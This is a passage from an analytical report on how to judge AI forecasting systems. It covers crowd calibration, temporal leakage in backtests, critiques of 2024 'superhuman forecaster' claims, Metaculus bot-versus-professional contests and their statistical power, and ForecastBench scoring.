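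A tournament with annual seasons needs questions that settle within months. The superforecasters' lead on forecasts made 300 days ahead is good evidence that their skill isn't limited to the last few weeks before an event, but it can't establish that the skill extends to forecasts made five or ten years ahead.

### A million crowd forecasts

In October 2026, Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University and colleagues published a much larger study of crowds in *PNAS*. They analyzed 1,014,122 forecasts on settled questions and contracts from Metaculus and the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold. The data cover ten years and twelve subject areas, with horizons from hours to years.

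Overall, the crowds were very well calibrated. Events given a *p*% chance happened about *p*% of the time, according to the abstract by Gilead and colleagues quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026). NEWSru.co.il's Russian-language report *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) adds that calibration was already good after the first quarter of a contract's life. Forecasts became more accurate as the event approached, mainly because the crowds got better at separating events that would happen from events that wouldn't.

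Good calibration alone is a modest achievement, since someone who knows only the base rates can have it. Opposite biases can also cancel out in an overall average. Gilead and colleagues found that the crowds overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those involving elections. Governments are most likely to consult a crowd on these subjects.

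The researchers seem to have become more cautious before publication. Their preprint, *The knowability of the future*, suggested that the future "may be statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published abstract omits this and instead mentions the biases in "highly consequential areas".

The number of forecasts also makes the evidence on any one subject look stronger than it is. An election with ten candidates can produce ten contracts but has only one result, and a single war can settle dozens of questions. The biases measured on conflict questions may therefore be based on far fewer separate events than forecasts.

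If the biases persist, an AI could beat the crowd without understanding any particular crisis. Suppose a market gives each of a set of possible attacks a 20% chance, and 15% of them happen. The market's Brier score would be 0.13, and a program that lowered every price to 15% would score 0.1275. That lead of 0.0025 is about four times the gap between superforecasters and the best AI systems on ForecastBench, even though the program does nothing to distinguish more likely attacks from less likely ones.

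## Can an AI be tested on events that have already happened?

A forecasting tournament takes as long as the events it covers, but a developer comparing two versions of a system usually wants an answer the same week. Most developers therefore use backtests. They pick a past date, try to hide everything later from the system, ask it what will happen next, and compare its forecasts with what happened. Alur and colleagues tested Bridgewater's system this way on 322 prediction markets that had closed within seven weeks. They asked about each market as of five dates, for a total of 1,610 questions. When they tried the system on live markets, only 64 had closed by the time they calculated the scores.

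The weakness of backtests is temporal leakage. Even a little later information reaching the forecaster can decide a close comparison.

### How later information gets in

A language model's training data should contain nothing about events after its cutoff, but Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that developers publish cutoffs to tell users when answers may be out of date, not to guarantee that later text was excluded. They asked a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, when President Biden had met Xi Jinping that year. Its answer gave no meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November in San Francisco, a date that became public only on 8 November. This doesn't prove that its training data included text from after October, because newspapers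 were already discussing a November visit that month and the model may have guessed the day. Only a model's release date sets a firm limit on what its training data can include, though Paleka and colleagues think that using events from at least a few months after the stated cutoff would probably be enough to avoid the problem.

Most forecasting systems also search the web, and search engines are bad at excluding later material. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese group of atomic bomb survivors, and asked only for pages from before October 2024. One result was dated January 2024 but mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced that October. Alur and colleagues asked a search service about shares in the fashion company Tapestry as of 21 July 2024. It returned the share price from 23 July 2025, taken from a live display on a web page.

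Search results can hint at later events even if every page is correctly dated, because today's search engines rank old pages using what people now find important. A search for "wuhan" restricted to before December 2018 prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. A search for "jan 6" restricted to before 2020 brought up an article on how the US Electoral College works, although few people connected that date with American politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Filtering out articles that mention later events would not fix this. An older or simpler search method might, but it would probably find worse articles.

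The questions themselves can also reveal the answers. Suppose a developer in 2025 backtests a system on a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have settled by 2025 only if the answer was "no". A system that knows it is being tested in 2025 can work this out without knowing anything about her health. Similarly, one well-known test set contained only questions that had settled by January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could have settled so early only if the answer was "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that set revealed their answers this way, as did at least 10% in another set.

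Questions written from news reports have a different problem, because journalists mostly report things that happened. One such question asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the question strongly suggests that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues tested how much such hints help by training a small language model from 2021 on questions of this kind, without giving it any news. It got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right, on a set balanced so that always giving the same answer would score 50%. On questions from Metaculus and Manifold, it scored only 55% and 59%.

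These examples show how a system could get a good score without forecasting well. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved any published result would be worse without the flaws.

### A precedent from civil war research

Leakage has already misled political scientists. For decades they predicted civil wars with logistic regression, a simple statistical method that turns a weighted sum of risk factors into a probability. In the 2010s, several papers reported that more complex machine-learning models predicted civil wars far better, some almost perfectly.

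Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, found twelve papers on predicting civil war that had tested their models on separate data and published all their code and data. Four of these, all in leading journals, claimed that complex models beat logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan found errors in all four and in none of the other eight. After correction, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the four papers. In the fourth, their lead in the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

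Leakage in this research means any way the test data influence the model, not just information from a later date. For example, a researcher who fills gaps in a data set before dividing it into training and test cases lets the test cases affect the training. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, the journal version of the study, notes that leakage affects logistic regression too. But a complex model can probably exploit it more, so leakage can change the ranking as well as raise all the models' scores.

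Kapoor and Narayanan found these errors, none of which was visible in the text of the papers, by going through the code and repeating the analysis. An outsider can't do that if a company keeps its code and search records private. They also found that nine of the twelve papers gave no margin of error when comparing models. One paper reported an area of 0.85 for its model, but its test data contained only 11 outbreaks of civil war, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95.

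### The "superhuman" claims of 2024

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, announced that it had built a superhuman forecaster. Its system gave GPT-4o a set of news articles and asked it for a probability. In a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions, the system had a Brier score of 0.0934, against 0.0952 for the Metaculus crowd.

The system beat the crowd only after a statistical correction pushed its probabilities away from 50%. Without the correction, it scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd's score. The developers did not apply the same correction to the crowd's forecasts, although pooled human forecasts often benefit from it too.

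The lead was also tiny. A difference of 0.0018 per question adds up to about 0.32 over 177 questions. A single question could produce that much if the event happened and the system had given it an 80% chance while the crowd gave it 40%, so one leaked answer could explain the whole result. The developers had tried to filter out articles containing later information, but such a filter can't catch everything.

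Danny Halawi, the lead author of an earlier paper on AI forecasting, soon reported that the result did not hold up on a different set of questions. FutureSearch then published a critique of this paper and three others. It disclosed a conflict of interest, since it sells AI forecasting and a simple system with superhuman accuracy would have made much of its work obsolete. It also withdrew one accusation after readers pointed out that it had misread the Center's report. But its main objections, which were the failed replication, signs of leakage and the one-sided correction, don't depend on trusting the company. It also suggested asking whether the system would still beat the crowd if the crowd's forecasts were corrected in the same way.

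The other papers had different weaknesses. Halawi and colleagues wrote that their system "nears" the crowd, but its Brier score was 0.179 and the crowd's was 0.149. FutureSearch thought this was the best of the four papers and objected mainly to the wording, because the researchers themselves had treated a difference of 0.02 as large. Schoenegger and colleagues pooled the forecasts of twelve language models on 31 questions and reported that the pool was about as accurate as a human crowd. They counted two forecasters as equivalent if their Brier scores differed by no more than 0.081. The human crowd scored 0.19, so someone who always answered 50%, for a score of 0.25, would also have counted as equivalent.

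### Bridgewater's system

Alur and colleagues were much more careful. In their main backtest, on 498 ForecastBench questions, their system scored 0.1076 and the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.1110. If the two were equally accurate, a gap this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. That calculation accounts only for chance in which questions came up, not for variation in the system's answers to the same question.

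Their system also needed a correction that moved its forecasts away from 50%. Without it, the system scored 0.1125, slightly behind the superforecasters. But when they applied the same kind of correction to the superforecasters' forecasts, at the strength that helped those forecasts most, the corrected system still came out ahead. This answers FutureSearch's objection to the 2024 result.

To look for leakage, they had a language model read 4,411 search results and flag any that contained later information. It flagged 236. They then checked 502 results by hand, with these findings:

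| | Contained later information | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 9 | 412 |

Only about 20% of the model's flags were correct, and it missed 9 of the 25 real leaks. From these rates, Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of all search results leaked. That may be too low because the hand-checked sample overstates the share of leaks the model caught. Flagged results made up 16% of the sample but only 5% of the total. If 9 in every 421 unflagged results leaked, as in the sample, the overall rate would be about 3%.

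Either figure understates how many questions leakage could affect, because the system uses several search results for each question. If each question had ten independent results, each with a 1.65% chance of leaking, about 15% of questions would have at least one leak.

The effect on the score still seems to have been small. Alur and colleagues took a version of the system without its final steps, which scored 0.1159, and replaced its forecast with 50% on every question that had five or more flags. The score rose to only 0.1166. That increase is a fifth of the system's 0.0034 lead over the superforecasters, so the detected leaks probably don't explain the lead. But the check can't measure leaks that the language model missed, hints from the ranking of search results, or anything the underlying model learned in training. A few leaks would be enough to matter, because the lead adds up to only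 about 1.7 over 498 questions, equivalent to five questions like the one in the Center for AI Safety example.

The underlying model was OpenAI's o3. Alur and colleagues give its cutoff as October 2023 in one passage and 31 May 2024 in another. The system had to forecast as of 21 July 2024, so the later date would leave a margin of less than two months. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so the release date can't rule out leakage for questions that settled before then.

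Another of their experiments shows how misleading a backtest can be. On the 1,610 market questions, an open-weight OpenAI model called OSS-120b scored 0.1076, beating every other model they tried and the market price (0.1106). They then found that 17% of its news searches had returned information from after the forecast date, affecting 57% of the questions, and called its apparent success a "mirage". The 1.65% figure for their own system may therefore not hold for another model, even one using the same search tools.

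The live test avoided these problems because nobody knew the outcomes yet. On the 64 markets that had closed, the system scored 0.1002 and the market price scored 0.1111. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that 64 markets are too few to tell the two apart, and the test included no superforecasters. All 64 markets closed within two weeks of the first forecasts.

The same system without search scored 0.361 on these live markets, worse than always answering 50%. In the backtest, a version without search had scored 0.116 on market questions. Leakage from training could produce this pattern, but so could harder questions or o3's knowledge being more than a year old by August 2025.

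### Can a model ignore what it knows?

Xu and colleagues distinguish leakage through a system's inputs from leakage through its training data. A developer can filter the inputs, but can't easily remove what a model has learned. Some researchers have instead tried telling the model to ignore it.

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to answer 477 Metaculus questions using only what they could have known before 2023. Of these questions, 201 had settled before all of the models' cutoffs and 276 after all of them. If the instruction had worked, the models should have been about equally accurate on both sets, but it closed only 48% of the gap in accuracy.

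The instruction worked worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33% of the gap, compared with 91% for business questions. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events such as elections are harder for a model to suppress. Asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% chance, on the grounds that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had already ratified the accession. Neither had done so before 2023.

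Most leaks were harder to spot, so a buyer can't rule out leakage by reading a system's explanations. Three of the models had extra training in step-by-step reasoning, and nearly 99% of their written explanations contained no sign of later knowledge. Yet when they answered directly, their remaining gap in Brier score was larger than that of the other models, 0.086 against 0.064.

Human forecasters found the two sets of questions almost equally difficult, with scores of 0.232 and 0.243, so the later questions were probably not much harder. However, the models had less knowledge relevant to events long after 2023, which could account for part of the gap. Li and colleagues provide better evidence by following two models quarter by quarter. Each became suddenly less accurate at its own cutoff, GPT-5.1 in September 2024 and DeepSeek-V3.2 in January 2025. If harder questions were the cause, both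 should have got worse at the same time.

### Measuring and correcting leakage

Developers often check for leakage by comparing a model's accuracy before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check is unreliable. (Stadie also worked on the Bridgewater system.) They tested five leading models only on questions that had settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, by up to 0.061, which the usual check would count as leakage. This is probably because a model's knowledge becomes more out of date as time passes after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie prove that a backtest's scores alone can't separate this legitimate advantage from leakage, however many questions it includes.

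They also explain why partial leakage matters so much. Suppose leaked information moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way from what the model would honestly have said to the actual outcome. The error shrinks to (1 − *w*) of its original size, and the Brier score squares the error:

Score with leakage = (1 − *w*)² × honest score

For an event that happened, and that the model would honestly have given a 40% chance, the scores are:

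| Fraction of the way to the outcome | Forecast | Brier score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.36 | None |
| 0.3 | 58% | 0.18 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.09 | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

A vague memory that gets the model halfway to the answer thus removes three-quarters of the penalty. The benefit is greatest for surprising, widely reported events, such as many wars and coups, because a forecast made without that memory would have been badly wrong and the training data contain a lot about the outcome. An average such as "1.65% of search results" can therefore hide serious leakage on the questions a government cares about most.

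Measuring the effect of leakage requires a comparison. One option is to compare the model's accuracy just before and after its training cutoff. Without leakage, accuracy should change gradually over time, whereas memorised answers stop at the cutoff, so a sudden drop there suggests leakage. The other option is to compare the model with a second one that can't have seen the answers but whose knowledge goes out of date at a similar rate. If the suspect model's Brier score rises by 0.05 between the earlier and later questions and the clean model's rises by 0.02, the remaining 0.03 is the estimated effect of leakage. Adding it to the suspect model's Brier score on the earlier questions gives a corrected score.

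Zhang and Stadie tested these methods by training two copies of a language model on almost identical text. One copy was trained on documents that gave the outcomes of forecasting questions, and the other on the same documents with the outcomes removed. Including the outcome in a single document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, roughly three times the Bridgewater system's lead over superforecasters. Including it in 64 documents improved the score by 0.063. The cutoff method detected the leakage but overestimated it, giving 0.052 when the true average was 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", and the model had learned to favor "no" in general, which made its forecasts worse on later questions and exaggerated the drop at the cutoff.

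When Zhang and Stadie applied the methods to leading models, they found one clear sign of leakage, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its advantage over live forecasts by related OpenAI models fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. Its advantage over models from other companies fell by 0.034, which could have been chance. They found no significant leakage in the other models, but their tests could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 or more. Leakage one-tenth that size would still be larger than the gap between the Bridgewater system and the superforecasters, so a finding of no significant leakage offers little reassurance in a contest that close.

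### What a clean backtest can still show

Developers can make backtests much cleaner by using questions from well after the model's training cutoff, preferably after its release, and by having the model search a stored archive of articles instead of today's web. They can also drop any question that could have settled only one way by the date of the test. The human forecasts used for comparison need to come from the same date as the AI's.

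Testing on past events is useful for choosing between versions of a system, as long as the versions have the same opportunity to see later information. Alur and colleagues found that averaging ten forecasts gave a score of 0.1140, compared with 0.1182 for a single forecast. Both used the same search tools, so leakage is unlikely to explain the difference. Leakage is a more serious worry in their comparison of versions with and without search, because search is one way a system can see later information.

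A bad result is also easier to trust than a good one, because leakage usually helps the AI. A system that still loses to the crowd would probably lose in a live test too. Halawi and colleagues' system scored 0.179 against the crowd's 0.149, which is good evidence that it was behind the crowd in 2024.

Even without leakage, a backtest on one period can reward a lucky bet. Suppose two parties are equally likely to win an election, and each of many later events has a two-thirds chance of happening if the first party wins and a one-third chance if it loses. An honest forecaster gives each event 50% and gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). A forecaster who assumes the first party will win says 67%, and can expect a score of about 0.22 if that is right and 0.33 if it is wrong. When a developer tests many systems on the same period, the best-scoring system will probably be one that guessed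 the election correctly. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several separate periods with different starting dates, so that no single event decides the ranking.

The period available for clean tests is also getting shorter, because developers now release models sooner after their cutoffs and replace them more quickly. In December 2026, a clean backtest of a model with a December 2025 cutoff can only cover forecasts made at most one year ahead. An older model allows a longer test, but we may learn little from it about current systems.

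## How do AI systems fare against professionals in live contests, and are the contests large enough?

Live contests avoid temporal leakage, and Metaculus has run them between bots and its professional forecasters since 2024. The professionals finished ahead in all six seasons with published results, but their lead in the last two was so small that it could be due to chance.

### How the contests work

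Metaculus writes some of the questions for the contest and takes others from its main site, according to its announcement of the summer 2026 season. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, and ten professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus picked the shared questions largely at random from those due to open each week. Of these, 63 were yes-or-no, 27 were numeric, and 9 were multiple-choice.

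The pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots had only the last 90 minutes of that period, and Metaculus hid the pros' forecasts so that no bot could copy them. The pros may also have had some help from AI. De Neufville (2026) notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis.

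For the bot team, Metaculus picks the ten bots that score best on questions the pros don't answer. The top bots on any set of questions owe their rank partly to luck, so picking the team on the shared questions would tilt the comparison in the bots' favour. On yes-or-no questions, both teams use the median of their members' forecasts, whereas the Good Judgment Project and the intelligence analysts pooled their forecasts differently from each other.

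The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ pros' probability)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the pros did better. Suppose the bots give an event a 60% chance and the pros give it 75%. If it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(60/75), or about −22. If it doesn't, the bots score 100 × ln(40/25), or about +47, because they gave that outcome a 40% chance and the pros gave it 25%.

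This score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If the bots give an event a 1% chance, the pros give it 10%, and it happens, the bots score −230. That one question would lower their average over 99 questions by 2.3 points.

### Six seasons of results

The table shows the bot team's average score in each season. The 95% interval is the range of true gaps reasonably compatible with the results. The summer 2026 interval is an estimate from the published average and p-value.

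| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

A score of −20 means that when the pros gave the actual outcome a 60% chance, the bots typically gave it about 49%. With a score of −1.25, the bots typically gave it about 59.3%.

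The improvement between Q2 2025 and spring 2026 is about four times its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an average or difference), so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The seasons used different questions, though, and Wilson and Bash, who work at Metaculus, note that the 2024 contests had only yes-or-no questions. There is no comparable evidence of further progress since the spring. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.784 for the change in the gap from −1.25 to −0.26, meaning that chance would produce a change at least that large 78.4% of the time if the true gap had stayed the same.

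The summer gap has a p-value of 0.935. If the teams were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points in either direction 93.5% of the time. That doesn't mean there is a 93.5% chance that they are equally accurate. The summer interval is also much wider than the spring one, so the summer result is weaker evidence that the teams are close, even though its gap is smaller.

An average near zero can hide differences between types of question. Metaculus reports that in spring the bots scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on multiple-choice questions and +3.47 on numerical ones. The samples are small, but the yes-or-no score is the most relevant for someone who wants the probability of a coup.

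The pros also beat the bots on 64% of the questions that season, though many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Two equally matched teams would split 99 questions that unevenly only about 1% of the time. But a forecaster can win more questions and still be less accurate. Suppose many events each have a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 75% for each while another correctly says 70%. The first will win about seven times out of ten but score about 0.6 points worse on average.

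The pros looked stronger in the individual rankings. In spring, nine of the ten pros beat every bot. In summer, four did, and pros took six of the top ten places. Luck affects individual rankings more than the team comparison, because more people and bots can end up in the wrong order.

The team result applies only to the best bots. When Wilson pooled all 274 summer bots, their score against the pros fell to −12.08. The result also doesn't apply to an ordinary chatbot. In spring, Metaculus entered 65 bots of its own, most of which combined a commercial model with a news search and a short standard prompt. The best of them came 18th, although a bot of this kind had come first in early 2025. A ministry that gives a general-purpose model a news feed and asks it for probabilities shouldn't expect to match the bot team.

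### Bots at the top of the Metaculus Cup

Bots have done better in the Metaculus Cup, which anyone can enter. Humans took the first two places in the spring 2026 Cup, ahead of Preseen's bot. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, a bot called laertes was first, an entry from the London company Mantic was fifth, and bots held five of the top ten places. Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026), an article by an AI agent, reports that Mantic finished ahead of all 676 participants. The fall Cup is still running and ends on 1 January 2027.

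The number of people a bot beat is a poor guide to how strong the competition was. Eclibra calls the 676 participants superforecasters in its headline, but Metaculus (2026) invites "forecasters new and experienced" to the Cup. Many entrants also answer few questions. The spring Cup had 1,130 human entrants, but only 54 forecasters answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

Mantic did much worse against the pros in spring. On the 99 shared questions, its bot came 19th among pros and bots ranked individually, with an average score about half that of the best pro. The company may have improved the bot by summer, but four pros still beat every bot in the summer contest that included pros.

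De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares the Cup results to exhibition matches and doesn't think they establish that bots are equal to humans. But Astral Codex Ten infers from the spring standings that humans and AIs are "in a statistical dead heat". A Cup has only about fifty questions, too few for the standings to distinguish a dead heat from a substantial lead for either side.

### How many questions does it take?

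The number of questions needed depends on the size of the true gap between the two forecasters and on how much the difference in their scores varies from question to question. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of those differences divided by the square root of the number of questions, so using four times as many questions halves the standard error.

Researchers usually call a gap statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens by chance 5% of the time when there is no true gap. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured gap would fall short of that threshold half the time. To have an 80% chance of passing it, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Since 2.8² is 7.84, this gives:

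Questions needed = 7.84 × (standard deviation ÷ true gap)²

Suppose the difference in Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.15, roughly what we would expect if two forecasters typically differ by 16 percentage points about events that have a 70% chance of happening.

| True gap in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 441 |
| 0.01 | 1,764 |
| 0.005 | 7,056 |
| 0.0006 | 490,000 |

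The 0.02 gap is superforecasters' lead over GPT-4.5 in October 2025, and 0.0006 is the later gap between superforecasters and the best AI systems on ForecastBench. Comparing forecasters who agree more closely takes fewer questions. If they typically differ by about 5 points, the standard deviation is about 0.05 and the numbers in the table fall by a factor of nine. Detecting a gap of 0.0006 would still take about 54,000 questions.

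If the standard deviation is 0.15, a contest with fifty questions, about as many as in a Cup, would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 0.06. That gap is three times the lead superforecasters had over GPT-4.5.

The formula also applies to Metaculus's head-to-head scores. In Q2 2025, the interval implies a standard deviation of about 42 points. Detecting a true gap of 20 points would have required only about 34 questions, and the teams shared 93. The result was decisive, as Metaculus calculated that if the teams were equally accurate, the pros would get a lead this large only about once in 100,000 contests.

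By spring 2026, the standard deviation had fallen to about 18 points, probably because the teams' forecasts had become more similar, but the gap had shrunk far more. Detecting a true gap of 1.25 points would take about 1,650 questions, or more than five years at 99 questions a season and three seasons a year. By then, developers would have replaced every bot several times.

Averaging the spring and summer results, weighted by their precision, reduces the uncertainty a little. The average is about −1.0, with a 95% interval from −4.1 to 2.1. This assumes the bot team was equally good in both seasons, although its members and their underlying models may have changed.

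### Why related questions count for less

These calculations assume that each question provides separate evidence, but many political questions depend on the same event. Suppose a contest has five questions about whether two countries will sign a ceasefire by June, whether their leaders will meet, whether a border crossing will reopen, whether an airline will resume flights, and whether the oil price will fall below $70. A bot may beat the pros on all five or lose on all five, depending on whether it is right about the ceasefire.

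Correlation measures how closely the results on two questions go together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always match. What matters here is the correlation between score differences, meaning how far one forecaster tends to beat the other on related questions by similar margins. If questions come in groups of equal size, then:

Effective number = number of questions ÷ (1 + (group size − 1) × correlation)

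If 100 questions come in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they provide only as much evidence as 33 independent questions. If all 100 have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, they count as about nine, and adding more questions of the same kind would never raise that number above ten. A contest held during one war or one election campaign can therefore have thousands of questions and still provide little evidence of how a bot would do in the next one.

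Asking the same question on different dates creates the same problem. Bridgewater's backtest asked about each market on five dates. If the score differences for each market had a correlation of 0.8 across those dates, the 1,610 market questions would count as about 383 independent ones.

Metaculus gives some related questions less weight when it ranks the bots, though the top ten bots in spring would have been the same without these weights. But the 99 questions shared with the pros all count equally, and the published interval treats them as independent. Even an average correlation of 0.02 between the score differences on these questions would reduce the effective number of questions to about 33 and widen the interval to about −7.5 to 5.0. Nobody has published an estimate of that correlation.

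### When does a small difference establish parity?

A contest with too few questions will usually find no significant difference even between forecasters who differ widely in skill, so that result doesn't establish parity. If it did, a developer could best support a claim of parity by running the smallest possible contest. Metaculus warns readers not to interpret the spring result as a tie.

Researchers can establish parity, within limits, with an equivalence test. Before the contest, they set a margin, the largest gap they would consider unimportant. Afterwards, they calculate a 90% interval for the gap. If the whole interval lies within the margin on both sides of zero, they can conclude that the forecasters are equivalent for that purpose. A small or noisy contest will usually fail the test because it produces a wide interval. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines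 two tests at the 5% level, one for each side.

In spring 2026, the 90% interval for the gap was about −4.3 to 1.8, so the bots would have passed with a margin of 5 points but failed with a margin of 3. The summer interval was about −5.6 to 5.0, so they would have failed with either margin, even though the measured gap was smaller. These calculations only illustrate the method, since anyone who chose a margin of 5 now could be choosing it because the spring result passes.

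The margin should depend on what the forecasts are for. With a margin of 5 points, the bots could give the actual outcome 57% where the pros gave it 60% and still count as equivalent. That may be close enough for screening a long list of countries, but not for a trader. The margin should also be small enough to exclude forecasters who are clearly worse. The pool of all 274 summer bots was 12 points behind the pros, so a margin of 13 would be too wide. The margin that Schoenegger and colleagues used in 2024 was too wide for the same reason.

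Equivalence tests need large samples too. If two forecasters are truly equal, the number of questions for an 80% chance of passing is:

Questions needed = 8.56 × (standard deviation ÷ margin)²

An equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 in Brier score needs about 1,930 questions if the standard deviation is 0.15. For the Metaculus teams, with a margin of 3 points and the spring standard deviation of 18, it needs only about 310. Metaculus plans for 300 to 500 questions in each season's bot tournament, so it could run a useful equivalence test if the pros answered all of them, though that would take at least three times as much of their time. Scores seem to have varied more in summer. If the pros answered about 100 questions that season, the standard deviation was about 32 points, and the same test would need nearly 1,000 questions.

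### What happens when a hundred bots enter

The more bots enter a contest, the more likely it is that one of them will seem to beat the humans by luck. Suppose 100 bots are exactly as accurate as the pros, and someone tests whether each bot beat them, using a test that a bot with no advantage passes 5% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one bot passes is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

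On average, five would pass. With 274 bots, as in summer 2026, about 14 would.

The tests aren't independent, because the bots answer the same questions and many use the same underlying models. If all 100 bots were identical, they would all pass or all fail, so the chance that any passed would be only 5%. For real bots, the chance is somewhere between 5% and 99.4%. But the average number of false successes is still five, however similar the bots are.

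Luck also inflates the winner's score. The top ten bots in spring had 95% intervals about 8.5 points wide on average, which implies a standard error of about 2.2 points. Among 100 equally good bots with independent errors of that size, the best would typically score about 5.4 points above its true level. The highest and lowest average scores in the top ten differed by 5.7 points, so luck could account for much of the ranking.

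A company that enters several bots can choose to advertise only its best result. Preseen's two bots in the spring tournament came second and fifth, so both did well.

One remedy is to make the test stricter. With 100 bots, an organiser could divide the 5% threshold by 100 and require a result that chance would produce only 0.05% of the time. This keeps the chance of any false success at or below 5%, but each bot needs almost three times as many questions to have the same chance of passing. Holding a second contest usually takes fewer questions in total. The organiser names the winning bot before the new questions open and tests only that bot against the pros, at the ordinary 5% level.

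## Have AI systems matched superforecasters, or the market prices they are shown?

ForecastBench has many more questions than Metaculus's contests with professionals, because the Forecasting Research Institute releases 500 every two weeks and settles them automatically. Its weakness is that superforecasters answered its questions only once, in July 2024, and today's AI systems have answered entirely different ones. The Institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but had published no results from it by early December. In November, after talking to people at the Institute, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but his ForecastBench evidence was still the July 2026 finding of likely parity.

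### How the benchmark works

Half of the 500 questions are dataset questions, which software generates by filling in templates with data from public databases. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December 2025 than its 30-day average over the previous year. Another was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular world record a month later. Forecasters give a separate probability for each of up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

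The other half are market questions, which the Institute takes from Manifold, Polymarket, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. These have included whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties in a four-month period, and whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. On the main leaderboard, AI systems can see the market price for each of these questions, or the crowd's combined forecast if the platform has no trading. The price is ten days old by the time forecasts are due. Teams can use any tools, including web searches that might find a newer price.

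In the first round, people and AI models answered the same 200 questions. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reported a Brier score of 0.096 for the superforecasters' median forecast, 0.121 for the public's and 0.122 for the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer systems have answered different questions, which may be easier or harder, so the Institute now adjusts every score for difficulty.

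On a market question, the adjusted score is the forecaster's squared error minus the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due, so a negative score means the forecaster beat the market. Suppose the price is 60%, a forecaster says 70%, and the event happens. The squared error is 0.16 for the price and 0.09 for the forecaster, so the adjusted score is −0.07.

Dataset questions have no market price, so the Institute uses a statistical model to estimate each question's difficulty and each forecaster's accuracy together. AI models that answered both older and newer questions link the two sets. Suppose an older model trailed the superforecasters by 0.03 in 2024, and a newer model beats it by 0.03 today. The adjustment puts the newer model level with the superforecasters. But if the older model's accuracy has worsened by 0.01 because its knowledge is out of date, the newer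 model is 0.01 behind them. The Institute reduces this problem by excluding models from the calculation once they are more than a year past their training cutoff.

The Institute then converts the adjusted scores to the Brier Index. For market questions, the formula is:

Index = 100 × (1 − √(average error of the price + adjusted score))

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recomputed these figures from the benchmark's public data. In August 2026 the price had an average error of 0.0769 and the superforecasters had an adjusted score of −0.0173, which gives them an index of 75.6 on market questions alone. Their overall score of 68.9 also includes the dataset questions, with each half weighted equally. They have 57 settled market questions and 521 settled dataset questions (counting each date separately), so one market question counts about nine times as much as one dataset question.

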